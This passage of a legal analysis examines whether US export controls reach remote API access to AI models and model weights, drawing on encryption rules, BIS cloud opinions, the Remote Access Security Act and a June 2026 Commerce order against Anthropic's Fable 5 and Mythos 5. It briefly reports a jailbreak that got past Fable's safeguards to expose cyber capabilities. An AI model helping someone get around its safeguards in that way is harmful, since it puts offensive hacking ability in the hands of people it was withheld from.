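**Installation without substantial support.** The exemption for ordinary software has this condition too. BXA's 2000 rule set a similar condition for retail products. It defined substantial support as a service contract or other significant help beyond the minimum, and did not count calls to a help desk. M's customers install nothing, but if the condition is meant to exclude products that bring the seller into close contact with each buyer, M satisfies it, because millions of people use M without ever speaking to its owner. However, M stops working the moment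 its owner stops running it, so its users depend on the supplier more than they would under any service contract. A small open-weight model meets the condition because free programs can install it on a laptop. A very large one may need a room full of equipment and a team of engineers, but it still meets the wording, because the condition concerns the supplier's help and not the buyer's own resources.

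The supplier must give the government technical details on request, so that officials can check the other conditions. M's owner can do this as readily as the developer of an open-weight model. The owner can give officials these details without publishing them, so secrecy alone would not disqualify a product.

In January 2000 the note also limited encryption strength. It covered only products with keys of up to 64 bits for symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The Wassenaar states dropped the limit, and the United States followed in June 2002, so mass-market products could then use keys of any length. Bureau of Industry and Security guidance now states that its main encryption exception has no "unexportable" level of encryption, although some sales still need a licence. A similar rule for AI would probably need a limit, perhaps on the computing power used in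 training. Without one, the most capable model could become exempt by becoming popular, while a weaker model with few customers remained controlled.

M largely meets the conditions that limit what a user can do with the product, but largely fails those that assume the user has received it. For downloadable weights, the result is nearly the opposite.

### The separate path for source code

BXA regulated publicly available source code less strictly than finished products. Under the 2000 rule, a programmer could post encryption source code online without prior review. The programmer had to send BXA the web address or a copy by the time of posting, and could not require a fee or royalty from people who made commercial products with the code. Copyright alone did not count as such a requirement. Public code that did carry a fee or royalty could also go to any user without review, under a different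 exception with some reporting duties. Both kinds remained barred from the seven countries, but a programmer who posted code publicly was not held responsible just because someone in Iran might download it. E-mailing it to a person there without a licence was still an offence.

Code that a company kept private got stricter treatment. The company could export it only to non-government customers and only after a review.

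It seems odd that a finished program lost its retail status if users could easily alter its encryption, while public source code, which any programmer could alter, needed no review. BXA said this was partly to take account of open-source development, in which programmers share and improve one another's code. The difference also makes practical sense, because a review is useful if the product stays as the reviewers saw it, and public code soon changes.

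The rules for public encryption code loosened over time. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the distinction based on royalties and extended the same treatment to object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs, if that was also public. By February 2025, public encryption source code was outside the EAR, and the programmer had to notify the government only if the code used "non-standard cryptography", roughly meaning methods that are proprietary or unpublished. The Bureau kept the "functional capacity" explanation in the same section as this exemption. Officials could therefore regard software as functional and still exempt it once it was public, and their choice about whether to do so changed between 1996 and 2025.

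Under the source-code rules, one item's status also did not carry over to another. *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* explained that a company that built open-source encryption into a commercial product could not use the source-code exception for the product. The February 2025 text lists non-public encryption source code as a restricted item, with no exception for code whose compiled version is widely sold. This is the best precedent on M's status. Millions of people could have a working copy of a program on their own computers while its source code stayed private, and M's users have only API access, without a copy of the model.

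### Companies that provide a service

The 2000 rule also let internet and telecommunications companies abroad obtain any encryption product under the exception and use it to serve the general public. They could use retail products to provide any service to anyone, but they needed a licence to use non-retail products to provide services specifically for a government, such as running a private network for a ministry. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security stated that the EAR placed no additional restrictions on such companies, though sales of network infrastructure to most foreign governments still needed a licence.

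A subscriber to one of these services got an encrypted connection and no encryption product from the provider's racks. BXA therefore knew that people could use a function without holding the thing that performed it, and it cared which people they were. But it controlled the service through the equipment or software that an American company had sent to the provider. If M's owner sent a copy of M's weights to a cloud company in Singapore, the government could treat the transfer in the same way and forbid the cloud company to serve certain governments. If M stays in Virginia and customers in Singapore connect to it, no foreign provider receives a copy, so there is no export of a copy to which the government could attach the condition. (The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software in a similar arrangement.)

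The service provisions also allowed a product common enough to count as retail to support any service, but wide use of a service did not make the equipment behind it retail, even if the service had ten million subscribers.

### Where models fit

| What the developer offers | What the public receives | Can users alter it? | Can they use it without the supplier? | Treatment under the encryption rules |
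|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | A working copy | Not easily | Yes, once installed | Retail exception from 2000 to 2004; mass-market route, now without a limit on strength |
| Public source code | Text they can read, change and compile | Yes | Yes | Export on notice from 2000; later outside the EAR, with notice only for non-standard cryptography |
| Hosted service | Results | Only as far as the provider allows | No | Controls on the copy sent to the provider, none on the public's use as such |
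| Downloadable weights | A file that standard software can run and retrain | Yes | Yes | No category |

Encryption rules dealt with part of this dispute before it arose. Officials set different conditions for products and source code because someone who can rewrite a program can do more with it than someone who can only use it. They also recognized that controlling a product can be pointless once it is widely sold, and for a few years they applied that reasoning to equivalent products too.

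The encryption rules were not written with a service like M in mind, which lets almost anyone use a powerful function without giving anyone a copy. In 2000, makers usually lost control of a program once it was widely available. They could not get back a hundred thousand copies sold in shops, so sales volume was a fair measure of how futile a restriction would be. The number of accounts on M does not measure this, because its owner can still cut users off.

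Weights raise a different difficulty because the same file is both the usable product and the material for changing it. A browser's compiled program was hard to alter, and its source code had to be compiled before anyone could run it. Someone who downloads a model's weights can both run the model and retrain it. The outcome would therefore depend on which category was chosen. As a product, downloadable weights would fail the mass-market test because users can change them. As public source code, they would be free of the controls for much the same reason, since anyone can take them and work on them.

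## Whether giving remote access is an export

If M stays on servers in Virginia, people in Singapore can use it without its owner sending a copy abroad. The owner needs a licence to serve them only if giving them access counts as an export. BIS told cloud companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export of that software. In June 2026 the Commerce Department seemed to take the opposite view when it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners. It withdrew the order eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on it. The older view is therefore still the better guide to the law, although companies now have less reason to feel safe relying on it.

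### The cloud opinions

BIS issues advisory opinions, on request, about how the EAR apply to particular facts. In October 2008 it received questions about companies that rent out computing power over the internet so that customers can store data or run programs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

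The EAR regulate items, meaning goods, software and technology. A customer who rents an hour of processing gets results but no item, so there is nothing for a licence to cover. But if the provider also sends the customer a program for connecting to the service, it exports that program, though the EAR do not cover the program if it is publicly available. Unpublished manuals and instructions count as technology, so M's owner might be exporting technology when it sends a foreign customer a private technical guide, even if the customer's use of M is not an export.

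Since the service itself was outside the EAR, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. The provider also did not become the exporter when a customer sent its computing results abroad, because the customer got the main benefit from the transfer.

The opinion also covers a condition that restricted remote use. Under one licence exception for exporting computers, nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the exported machines, either in person or over a network. BIS said that this condition still applied when a foreign company used such a machine to provide a service outside the EAR, but it exempted clouds in which nobody could tell which machine was serving which user. So BIS could restrict remote access in 2009, but it did so through a condition on exported hardware.

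Some services need a licence even though they are outside the EAR's ordinary scope. Under the rule BIS quoted in 2009, an American company needs one for any service that it knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarised the opinions, explained that a provider does not have to police its servers but is responsible for what it does know. The companies in the 2009 request said they could not see what their customers were running, whereas M's owner can see a good deal. If the owner's filters flag a long series of prompts about making a nerve agent and the owner keeps serving the account, it would have trouble denying knowledge.

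The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed cloud providers' own staff in an opinion of 11 January 2011, listed in its *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS found that cloud companies need no deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who might see customers' controlled files. According to the National Law Review, BIS reasoned that the provider is not an exporter because it ships nothing to the user, and that there can be no deemed export without an exporter.

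Export Law Blog objected that the 2011 opinion overlooks the word "deemed". The rule treats anyone who lets a foreign national see controlled technology as an exporter, even if nothing is shipped. This objection seems right, and it makes the 2011 opinion the weakest of the three. But it concerns administrators who can open a file of technical drawings. M's subscribers cannot open M's weights, so the objection does little to show that M's owner releases anything to them.

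The 2014 opinion covers the arrangement most like an API. It concerns online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud, with "all its features and functions", instead of downloading it. The requester also asked whether some foreign governments could use sensitive encryption software on an American server if a company would need a licence to ship it to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that they could. It found no basis for requiring a licence, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, and no software is exported.

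An API call to M works the same way, since the user sends a prompt and gets back an answer. In the opinion, BIS also clearly rejected a capability test for jurisdiction. The software was on the control list and the customer was a foreign government that could use every function, but BIS still found no export because the software had not moved.

BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain when. In 2014, an ordinary program mostly returned the user's own data in another form. M's output can contain information that is new to the user, perhaps including how to make a controlled machine part. If such an answer is controlled technology, sending it to a customer abroad could be an export of that answer. The opinion therefore protects access to M as software but not all of M's output.

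### The Remote Access Security Act

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in a data centre elsewhere, and under the cloud opinions the rental itself is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control such access. Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the debate that those who can't buy the chips shouldn't be able to rent them either (Congressional Record, 2026).

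The House debate was about chips and China, but the bill's text covers much more. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network, of any item under US export jurisdiction, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The weights of M fall under that jurisdiction. One cosponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill applied to persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The House text contains no such limit, but a similar one appears in the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a separate bill introduced that December by Senator Dave McCormick and three colleagues.

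| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and persons of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Type of service | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Finding the secretary must make | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
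| Duration | No limit | Ten years |
| Could it cover API access to M? | Yes, after a finding of risk | Probably not |

M's service falls outside the Senate text because M's weights are not on the control list and, separately, because an API to a finished model is not computing infrastructure. The Senate bill uses the government's standards institute's definition of infrastructure, under which customers rent basic computing resources and load their own software onto them. M's service doesn't meet that definition because its customers use software that somebody else has loaded.

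*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the Senate definition too narrow even for chips, because a company could train a model on a managed platform without renting bare machines. It recommends adding such platforms to the definition. It also warns that if the law covers software services, as the House text appears to, BIS would gain clear authority over access to American AI models. IAPS does not oppose this outright and suggests that Congress could use the chance to set limits.

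The bill is some evidence that present law does not cover remote access. Its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and few members voted against the bill. But one chamber's vote is weak evidence of what an earlier statute means, and legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

There is no sign that either version had become law by early December 2026. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Senator Jim Banks was then urging the Senate to pass export-control measures, including legislation from McCormick, in the annual defence bill. It is unclear whether these measures include the remote access bill.

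### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The Miami Herald describes it as a public version of Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Fable came with safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable and approved its deployment.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

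The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something, with immediate effect. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that they had typically covered sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals worldwide, including those living in the United States who were not permanent residents.

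Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control statute lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for particular exports of any item subject to the EAR, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

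Both grounds are reasons for controlling an item, but they don't settle jurisdiction. Section 744.22(b) applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, so someone still has to show that a subscriber's use of Fable is one of these.

The military-intelligence ground also doesn't fit the order's scope well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it calls a worldwide requirement on this ground, covering every foreign person whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent". It's hard to see how a paralegal in Toronto who asks Fable to tidy up a contract poses a risk of diversion to Russian military intelligence. The government could reply that Anthropic cannot tell the paralegal from a spy who uses a Canadian address. That is a reasonable argument for a broad control, but Commerce did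 not explain its reasons in the letter.

Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure, asking Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the statute's section on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, according to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

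Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, lost access too.

### Anthropic's defence and the government's case

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the ability demonstrated was "widely available from other models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

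Anthropic also argued that narrow jailbreaks work against every company's safeguards, so a rule that recalled any model with one would stop nearly all new releases. This is a complaint about unequal treatment, and it would hold even if Fable were far more capable than its rivals. The argument about GPT-5.5, by contrast, is that the order achieves little because a foreigner who loses access to Fable can do the same thing with another model. In the terms used for M and N, this bears on the baseline question. It does not show that access to Fable isn't an export, and the statement did not claim that wide use had made Fable's weights public.

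The government's account was more alarming. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports what David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said publicly. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort when it refused. An official gave a similar account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), adding that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

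The two sides may have drawn different conclusions from the same demonstration. Anthropic looked at the flaws Fable had found. The government seems to have worried about what else the same jailbreak might unlock, since Fable was built to keep the public away from Mythos's hacking abilities. If a jailbreak could expose those abilities in full, GPT-5.5 would be the wrong comparison. But by Anthropic's account the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it never published evidence that the jailbreak went further. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's comparison, though that comparison covers only the ability shown in the demonstration.

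Its choice of GPT-5.5 is less helpful. GPT-5.5 was also a closed American model offered through an API, and Lutnick could have sent OpenAI the same letter. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to do so. As long as that was true, foreign users could switch to GPT-5.5, and the order did little to restrict the ability both models shared. An open-weight model with the same ability would have made a much stronger comparison, because Lutnick could not have recalled its weights with a letter. The four House members asked him whether the capability was present in other public models, "including open weight models".

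### Did the order cover access at all?

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the order might have controlled: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any use of the running models. A control on weights fits export law best because the weights are the technology. But it would not have affected subscribers, who never get the weights. It would mainly have affected foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them.

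Even that result depends on how lawyers classify weights. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled object code. If weights are technology, Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreign engineer in San Francisco work with them. If they are more like object code, it didn't need one, although sending the weights to another country would still have been an export.

Lutnick applied the requirement to the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States" and to its release to foreign nationals. IAPS doubts that this clearly covered remote use, because a subscriber can use a model without anyone sending it anywhere. It suggests that Anthropic interpreted the order as covering remote use when it shut the models down. Mayer Brown reads the order as treating API access as a release.

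Mayer Brown's reading looks right, mostly because of a letter Lutnick wrote two weeks later, on 26 June. In the letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he found the safeguards good enough to "permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model" and lifted the licence requirement for those partners and their foreign employees. If the order had covered only the weights, the partners would not have needed this exemption, because they were going to use Mythos and nothing suggests that they were going to receive its weights.

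The department's reading of its own order could still be unlawful. The three cloud opinions, which Mayer Brown says were still on the BIS website at the end of June, support the opposite reading. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that the 2016 rule defining "release" does too. In that rule, BIS said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology.

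According to the essay, Commerce is likely to reply that access amounts to release because users can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay's counterargument is an analogy to object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a release of the source. This is a good analogy for the deemed-export rule, but it would be less persuasive if distillation turned out to be much easier than reverse engineering.

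The government could make a better argument based on the models' outputs. Rozenshtein thinks that the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers answers that would help a foreign power carry out cyberattacks. This argument also fits the possibility BIS left open in 2014. But it would justify controlling only certain answers, and the order covered two entire models. Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the models helped people to make or use. The 2016 rule is also a problem for this argument, because an answer that nobody has yet asked for is at most potential technology.

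Other laws show that the US government can regulate services when the legal text covers them. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which rest on a different statute, expressly cover some "cloud-based services", and the 2009 opinion warned companies that they might need a Treasury licence even where the EAR required nothing. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that Commerce can simply borrow the Treasury's approach.

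### How the case ended

The letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and for the organisations named in an annex, which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable, the model the public had been using, stayed under the order. This decision makes more sense as a judgment about customers than about capability, since the less restricted model came back first. The government knew who the trusted partners were, while anyone with an account could use Fable.

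On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for the export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's explanation that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. If anything, the words "no longer" imply that the department had authority over access and had chosen to stop using it, and Lutnick did not concede that it had lacked that authority.

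A court might have settled whether giving remote access is an export. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a suit filed in Washington on 23 June by Legion LegalTech, a San Jose software company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

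Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Legion also raised the exemption for informational materials. Because the developers were in Canada, the court could not have decided the case under the special rules about foreigners inside the United States. It would have had to consider whether an American company sends a model abroad when someone abroad uses it.

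The court never ruled because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its law firm reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026). The June order is therefore a precedent for what the government may try, and companies will no doubt treat it as one, but it is not a court's interpretation of "export".

### The chip rule of November 2026

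On 19 November 2026 BIS brought in a rule whose title suggests that it had changed its mind about remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. (The same rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.)

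The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that work together as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several linked buildings.

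The control can also apply when the use of the chips changes after they have arrived. If an operator in Norway buys 5,000 chips for European customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

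The rule discusses remote access but does not make it an export. The licence covers the export, re-export or transfer of a chip, and the remote customer matters as part of the chip's end use. BIS treated exported computers in much the same way in the 2009 opinion. BIS's summary of the November changes lists neither a new definition of "export" nor a withdrawal of the cloud opinions, and the new control would work without either change, so the opinions seem to still stand. The rule may still make companies nervous about past conduct, because it includes statements about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable.

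The rule does not control ordinary API access to a model. M runs in Virginia, so nobody exports a chip to serve M's customers. If M's owner also ran M in a Norwegian data centre, a few thousand Chinese subscribers asking for recipes would use very little computing power.

A very large customer is harder to classify. The rule covers "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power", whether by a company or for it. Suppose a Chinese company bought so many answers from M that the Norwegian centre used a thousand chips to serve it. The company would not be renting machines, but the centre could be said to supply it with computing power indirectly. The exemption for recommender systems slightly favours this reading, since BIS would not have needed it if running finished software for a company never counted. But BIS wrote mostly about access that lets a company train or run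 advanced models of its own. Even if the broad reading is right, the operator would need a licence because of the chips, and neither M's weights nor its service would be controlled separately.

### If access is a release, is worldwide access publication?

The June order suggests a clever defence for a company in Anthropic's position. If the government insists that every reply releases the model, the company can answer that it has released the model to the whole world, and that material the whole world has is "published" and outside the EAR. For M, the argument would go like this:

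1. When M answers a foreign user, M's owner releases M to that user.
2. M's owner gives answers to almost anyone in the world who asks.
3. M's owner has therefore released M to the public.
4. Anything a company has released to the public is published.
5. M is therefore published, and its owner needs no licence.

Step 4 fails because published material has to be available to the public "without restrictions" on its further dissemination, while a release can be restricted and made to a single person. Suppose an aerospace company sends a controlled repair manual to 5,000 mechanics in sixty countries, under contracts that forbid them to copy it. The company has exported the manual 5,000 times but has not published it, and selling it to a million mechanics on the same terms would not publish it either. M's owner is in a similar position, except that its customers could not pass on the weights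 even if it allowed them to.

M's owner could try to repair the argument by pointing out that users, who do not have the weights, can usually share the answers. If the government treats answers as the model when it decides whether there has been a release, it should also treat them as the model when it decides what people can pass on. That demand for consistency is fair, but it helps only with answers that people have already received and are free to share. Somebody who reposts a thousand of M's replies has disseminated only those replies, and M can still write any number of others that nobody has seen.

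Step 1, that giving remote access is an export, is also doubtful, for the reasons BIS gave in 2014 and 2016. But if it is false, M's owner needs no defence, and if it is true, the argument still fails at step 4. The owner does better to dispute step 1 directly, as Legion did when it argued that the order exceeded the statute.

Fable had been public for three days when Lutnick's letter arrived. If wide API access made its weights publicly available, those three days of subscriptions would have ended the government's power over them for good. That abruptness alone doesn't refute the defence, because a developer can already end the EAR's control on its weights in an afternoon by posting them. But posting, unlike selling subscriptions, gives the public the weights.

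The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would avoid most of this difficulty, because it adds remote access to the statute as an activity separate from exports and transfers. BIS could then require a licence for foreign use of M without claiming that M's owner had released anything, so the owner could not argue that a claimed release was a publication. But the new power would cover only items under US export jurisdiction, so if M's owner posted the weights online and they became "published", BIS would probably lose control over both the weights and access to M.

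## When a comparable capability can be had elsewhere

N's owner can accept that M's weights are secret and still argue that refusing a licence for N is pointless, because foreigners can already use M. American officials have answered this baseline question in a general procedure called foreign availability, in the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, in a law about satellite pictures of Israel, and in the encryption rules of 2000, for products that matched a retail product in function. M's API would not help N's owner under the foreign availability procedure or the AI Diffusion Rule. The satellite law comes closer to a test that an API could meet, because it restricts the pictures and not the satellite.

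### Foreign availability

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which form Part 768 of the EAR, an exporter can ask the government to lift a control, or to grant a licence it has refused, because foreigners can get an equivalent item from someone else. Four things must be true of the equivalent item:

- It is "available-in-fact" to the country in question.
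- It comes from a non-US source.
- It is comparable in quality to the controlled item.
- There is enough of it to make the control ineffective.

Suppose N's owner wants to send N's weights to a customer in Vietnam, and a French company already sells Vietnamese customers API access to a closed model as good as N.

An item is available in fact if someone produces it in the country or if the country can obtain it from a third country. The French company's subscribers receive answers but no copy of the model, so on a literal reading the API does not make the model available in fact. Much of the evidence BIS suggests, such as shipping documents or an eyewitness report of the item operating in the country, applies only to an item that has arrived there. N's owner could submit local advertisements and sales contracts, which BIS also lists, but they would show only that people in Vietnam can buy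 the service.

The result changes if a Vietnamese company trained the model. The weights are then available in fact because the company produced them in Vietnam, even if it guards them as closely as M's owner guards its own. The definition does not require the producer to share the item with anyone. The company's API would be good evidence that the model exists and works, but the definition applies to the weights behind it. Counting domestic production makes sense for a rule about a country's military potential, since a government can often gain use of a model that one of its own companies holds.

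The French company counts as a non-US source, which the rule defines as a person outside US jurisdiction. M's owner does not qualify, no matter how many foreigners subscribe to M. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Anthropic cited in June 2026, does not qualify either, because the government could stop an American supplier itself. The French company's chips might complicate its position, because BIS also considers where an item's components come from, and most advanced AI chips rely on American technology.

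To be comparable in quality, the foreign item must have the characteristics that the control list specifies for the American one. It must also be similar in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. The French API may match N in function and performance, but if the list describes weights, the API lacks the main characteristic. It also compares poorly on service life, because the French company could end a customer's subscription, whereas a customer with N's weights could run them for as long as it had suitable computers. If BIS controls weights partly because their holders can remove safeguards, an API with its safeguards in place also differs in an attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

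Quantity is the easiest element for an API to meet. For a country on the rule's list of "controlled countries", such as Vietnam, the supply must be enough to satisfy the country's military needs. A provider with plenty of computing power could serve a whole defence ministry. But the ministry would have to send its prompts to a company in Paris that could read them or refuse to answer, so the API might meet little of Vietnam's military demand even if it met all of the civilian demand.

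For countries not on the list, the rule also offers faster licensing if an item of similar quality is available "without effective restrictions". An API that screens its customers and refuses some requests would have trouble meeting this condition, even if BIS agreed to treat access as an item.

A foreign open-weight model would make a far stronger case for foreign availability than the French API. Anyone in Vietnam could download it and copy it without limit, so the main dispute would be about its quality. When the commerce secretary lifts a control because of foreign availability, the secretary must also lift national-security controls on similar items that are no more sophisticated. One strong open-weight model from abroad could therefore end those controls for a whole group of weaker closed models.

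The president can override a finding of foreign availability for six months, and for up to twelve more, while the United States negotiates with the source country to end the supply. Such talks could end access through an API, since France could order its company to cut off Vietnamese users, but they could not take back weights that people in Vietnam had already downloaded. If the talks fail, BIS has to lift the licence requirement.

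N's owner might be unable to use this procedure, because it applies only to items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls for national-security purposes. The AI Diffusion Rule listed weights under "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism" instead, so Part 768 would not have covered them. Exporters also seem to use the procedure rarely. In an undated paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, BIS expected two submissions, each taking 255 hours of work. Part 768's list of controlled countries still includes Estonia and Romania, which joined NATO in 2004.

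### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came closest to writing an availability test for model weights in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule added ECCN 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would usually have refused one. The main exception was for companies that met security requirements and were based in the United States or in one of 18 countries and territories that BIS trusted, such as Canada, Japan and Taiwan.

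BIS based the limits of this control largely on what people could already get. It left out models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations because their weights were "already stored at locations across the globe" and foreign companies also offered such models. Note 1 to the entry exempted weights that were "published" as the EAR defines the term. Note 2 also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published model.

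The rationale for Note 2 was that anyone can download the best open-weight model, so a hostile government or terrorist group would have "no incentive to divert" (steal or obtain through a front company) the weights of a weaker closed model. This is convincing for models that are weaker at everything. But BIS proposed to compare models by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained mostly on chemistry could score below the best open model overall but be much better at planning the synthesis of a nerve agent, which would give a terrorist group good reason to steal it.

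The rule placed no new restrictions on APIs or on apps built on closed models. BIS presented this as an advantage, because controlling where weights are stored would let people everywhere keep using the most capable models. So the agency knew that foreigners could use closed models through APIs, but left that use out of the comparison in Note 2.

BIS's description of the risks suggests why. It noted that weights make a model's safeguards easier to remove, and warned that a terrorist group with the weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities" of a model. A subscription to M provides neither advantage, so M's popularity does little to reduce the incentive to steal N.

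The rule's list of who can take advantage of a closed model's capabilities is harder to defend. BIS named the model's developer, those who negotiate directly with developers or deployers, and thieves. This leaves out ordinary subscribers, who typically just accept standard terms, and it fits badly with the agency's own remarks about worldwide API access. BIS could have acknowledged these users and explained why having the weights would give them more.

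The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule. Two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, the head of BIS told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS formally rescinded it in the chip rule of November 2026, and Morrison Foerster confirms that this also removed the entry for model weights. The two notes are no longer law, but they remain the agency's most detailed answer to the baseline question for AI.

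### The scores of M and N

In a hypothetical case, officials combine several benchmarks into one score. The best open-weight model scores 60, N scores 70, and M, which people can use only through its owner's services, scores 75. The companies that made N and M each used more than 10^26 operations to train their models.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the threshold is 60, the score of the best published model. N scores higher, so its owner needs a licence to send the weights abroad, whatever M scores. A capability test that counts APIs would raise the threshold to 75. N scores below that, so its owner could send the weights to anyone the other export rules allow.

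| Situation | N's weights under the rule | N's weights if APIs count | M's weights under the rule | M's weights if APIs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Licence needed | Free | Licence needed | Licence needed |
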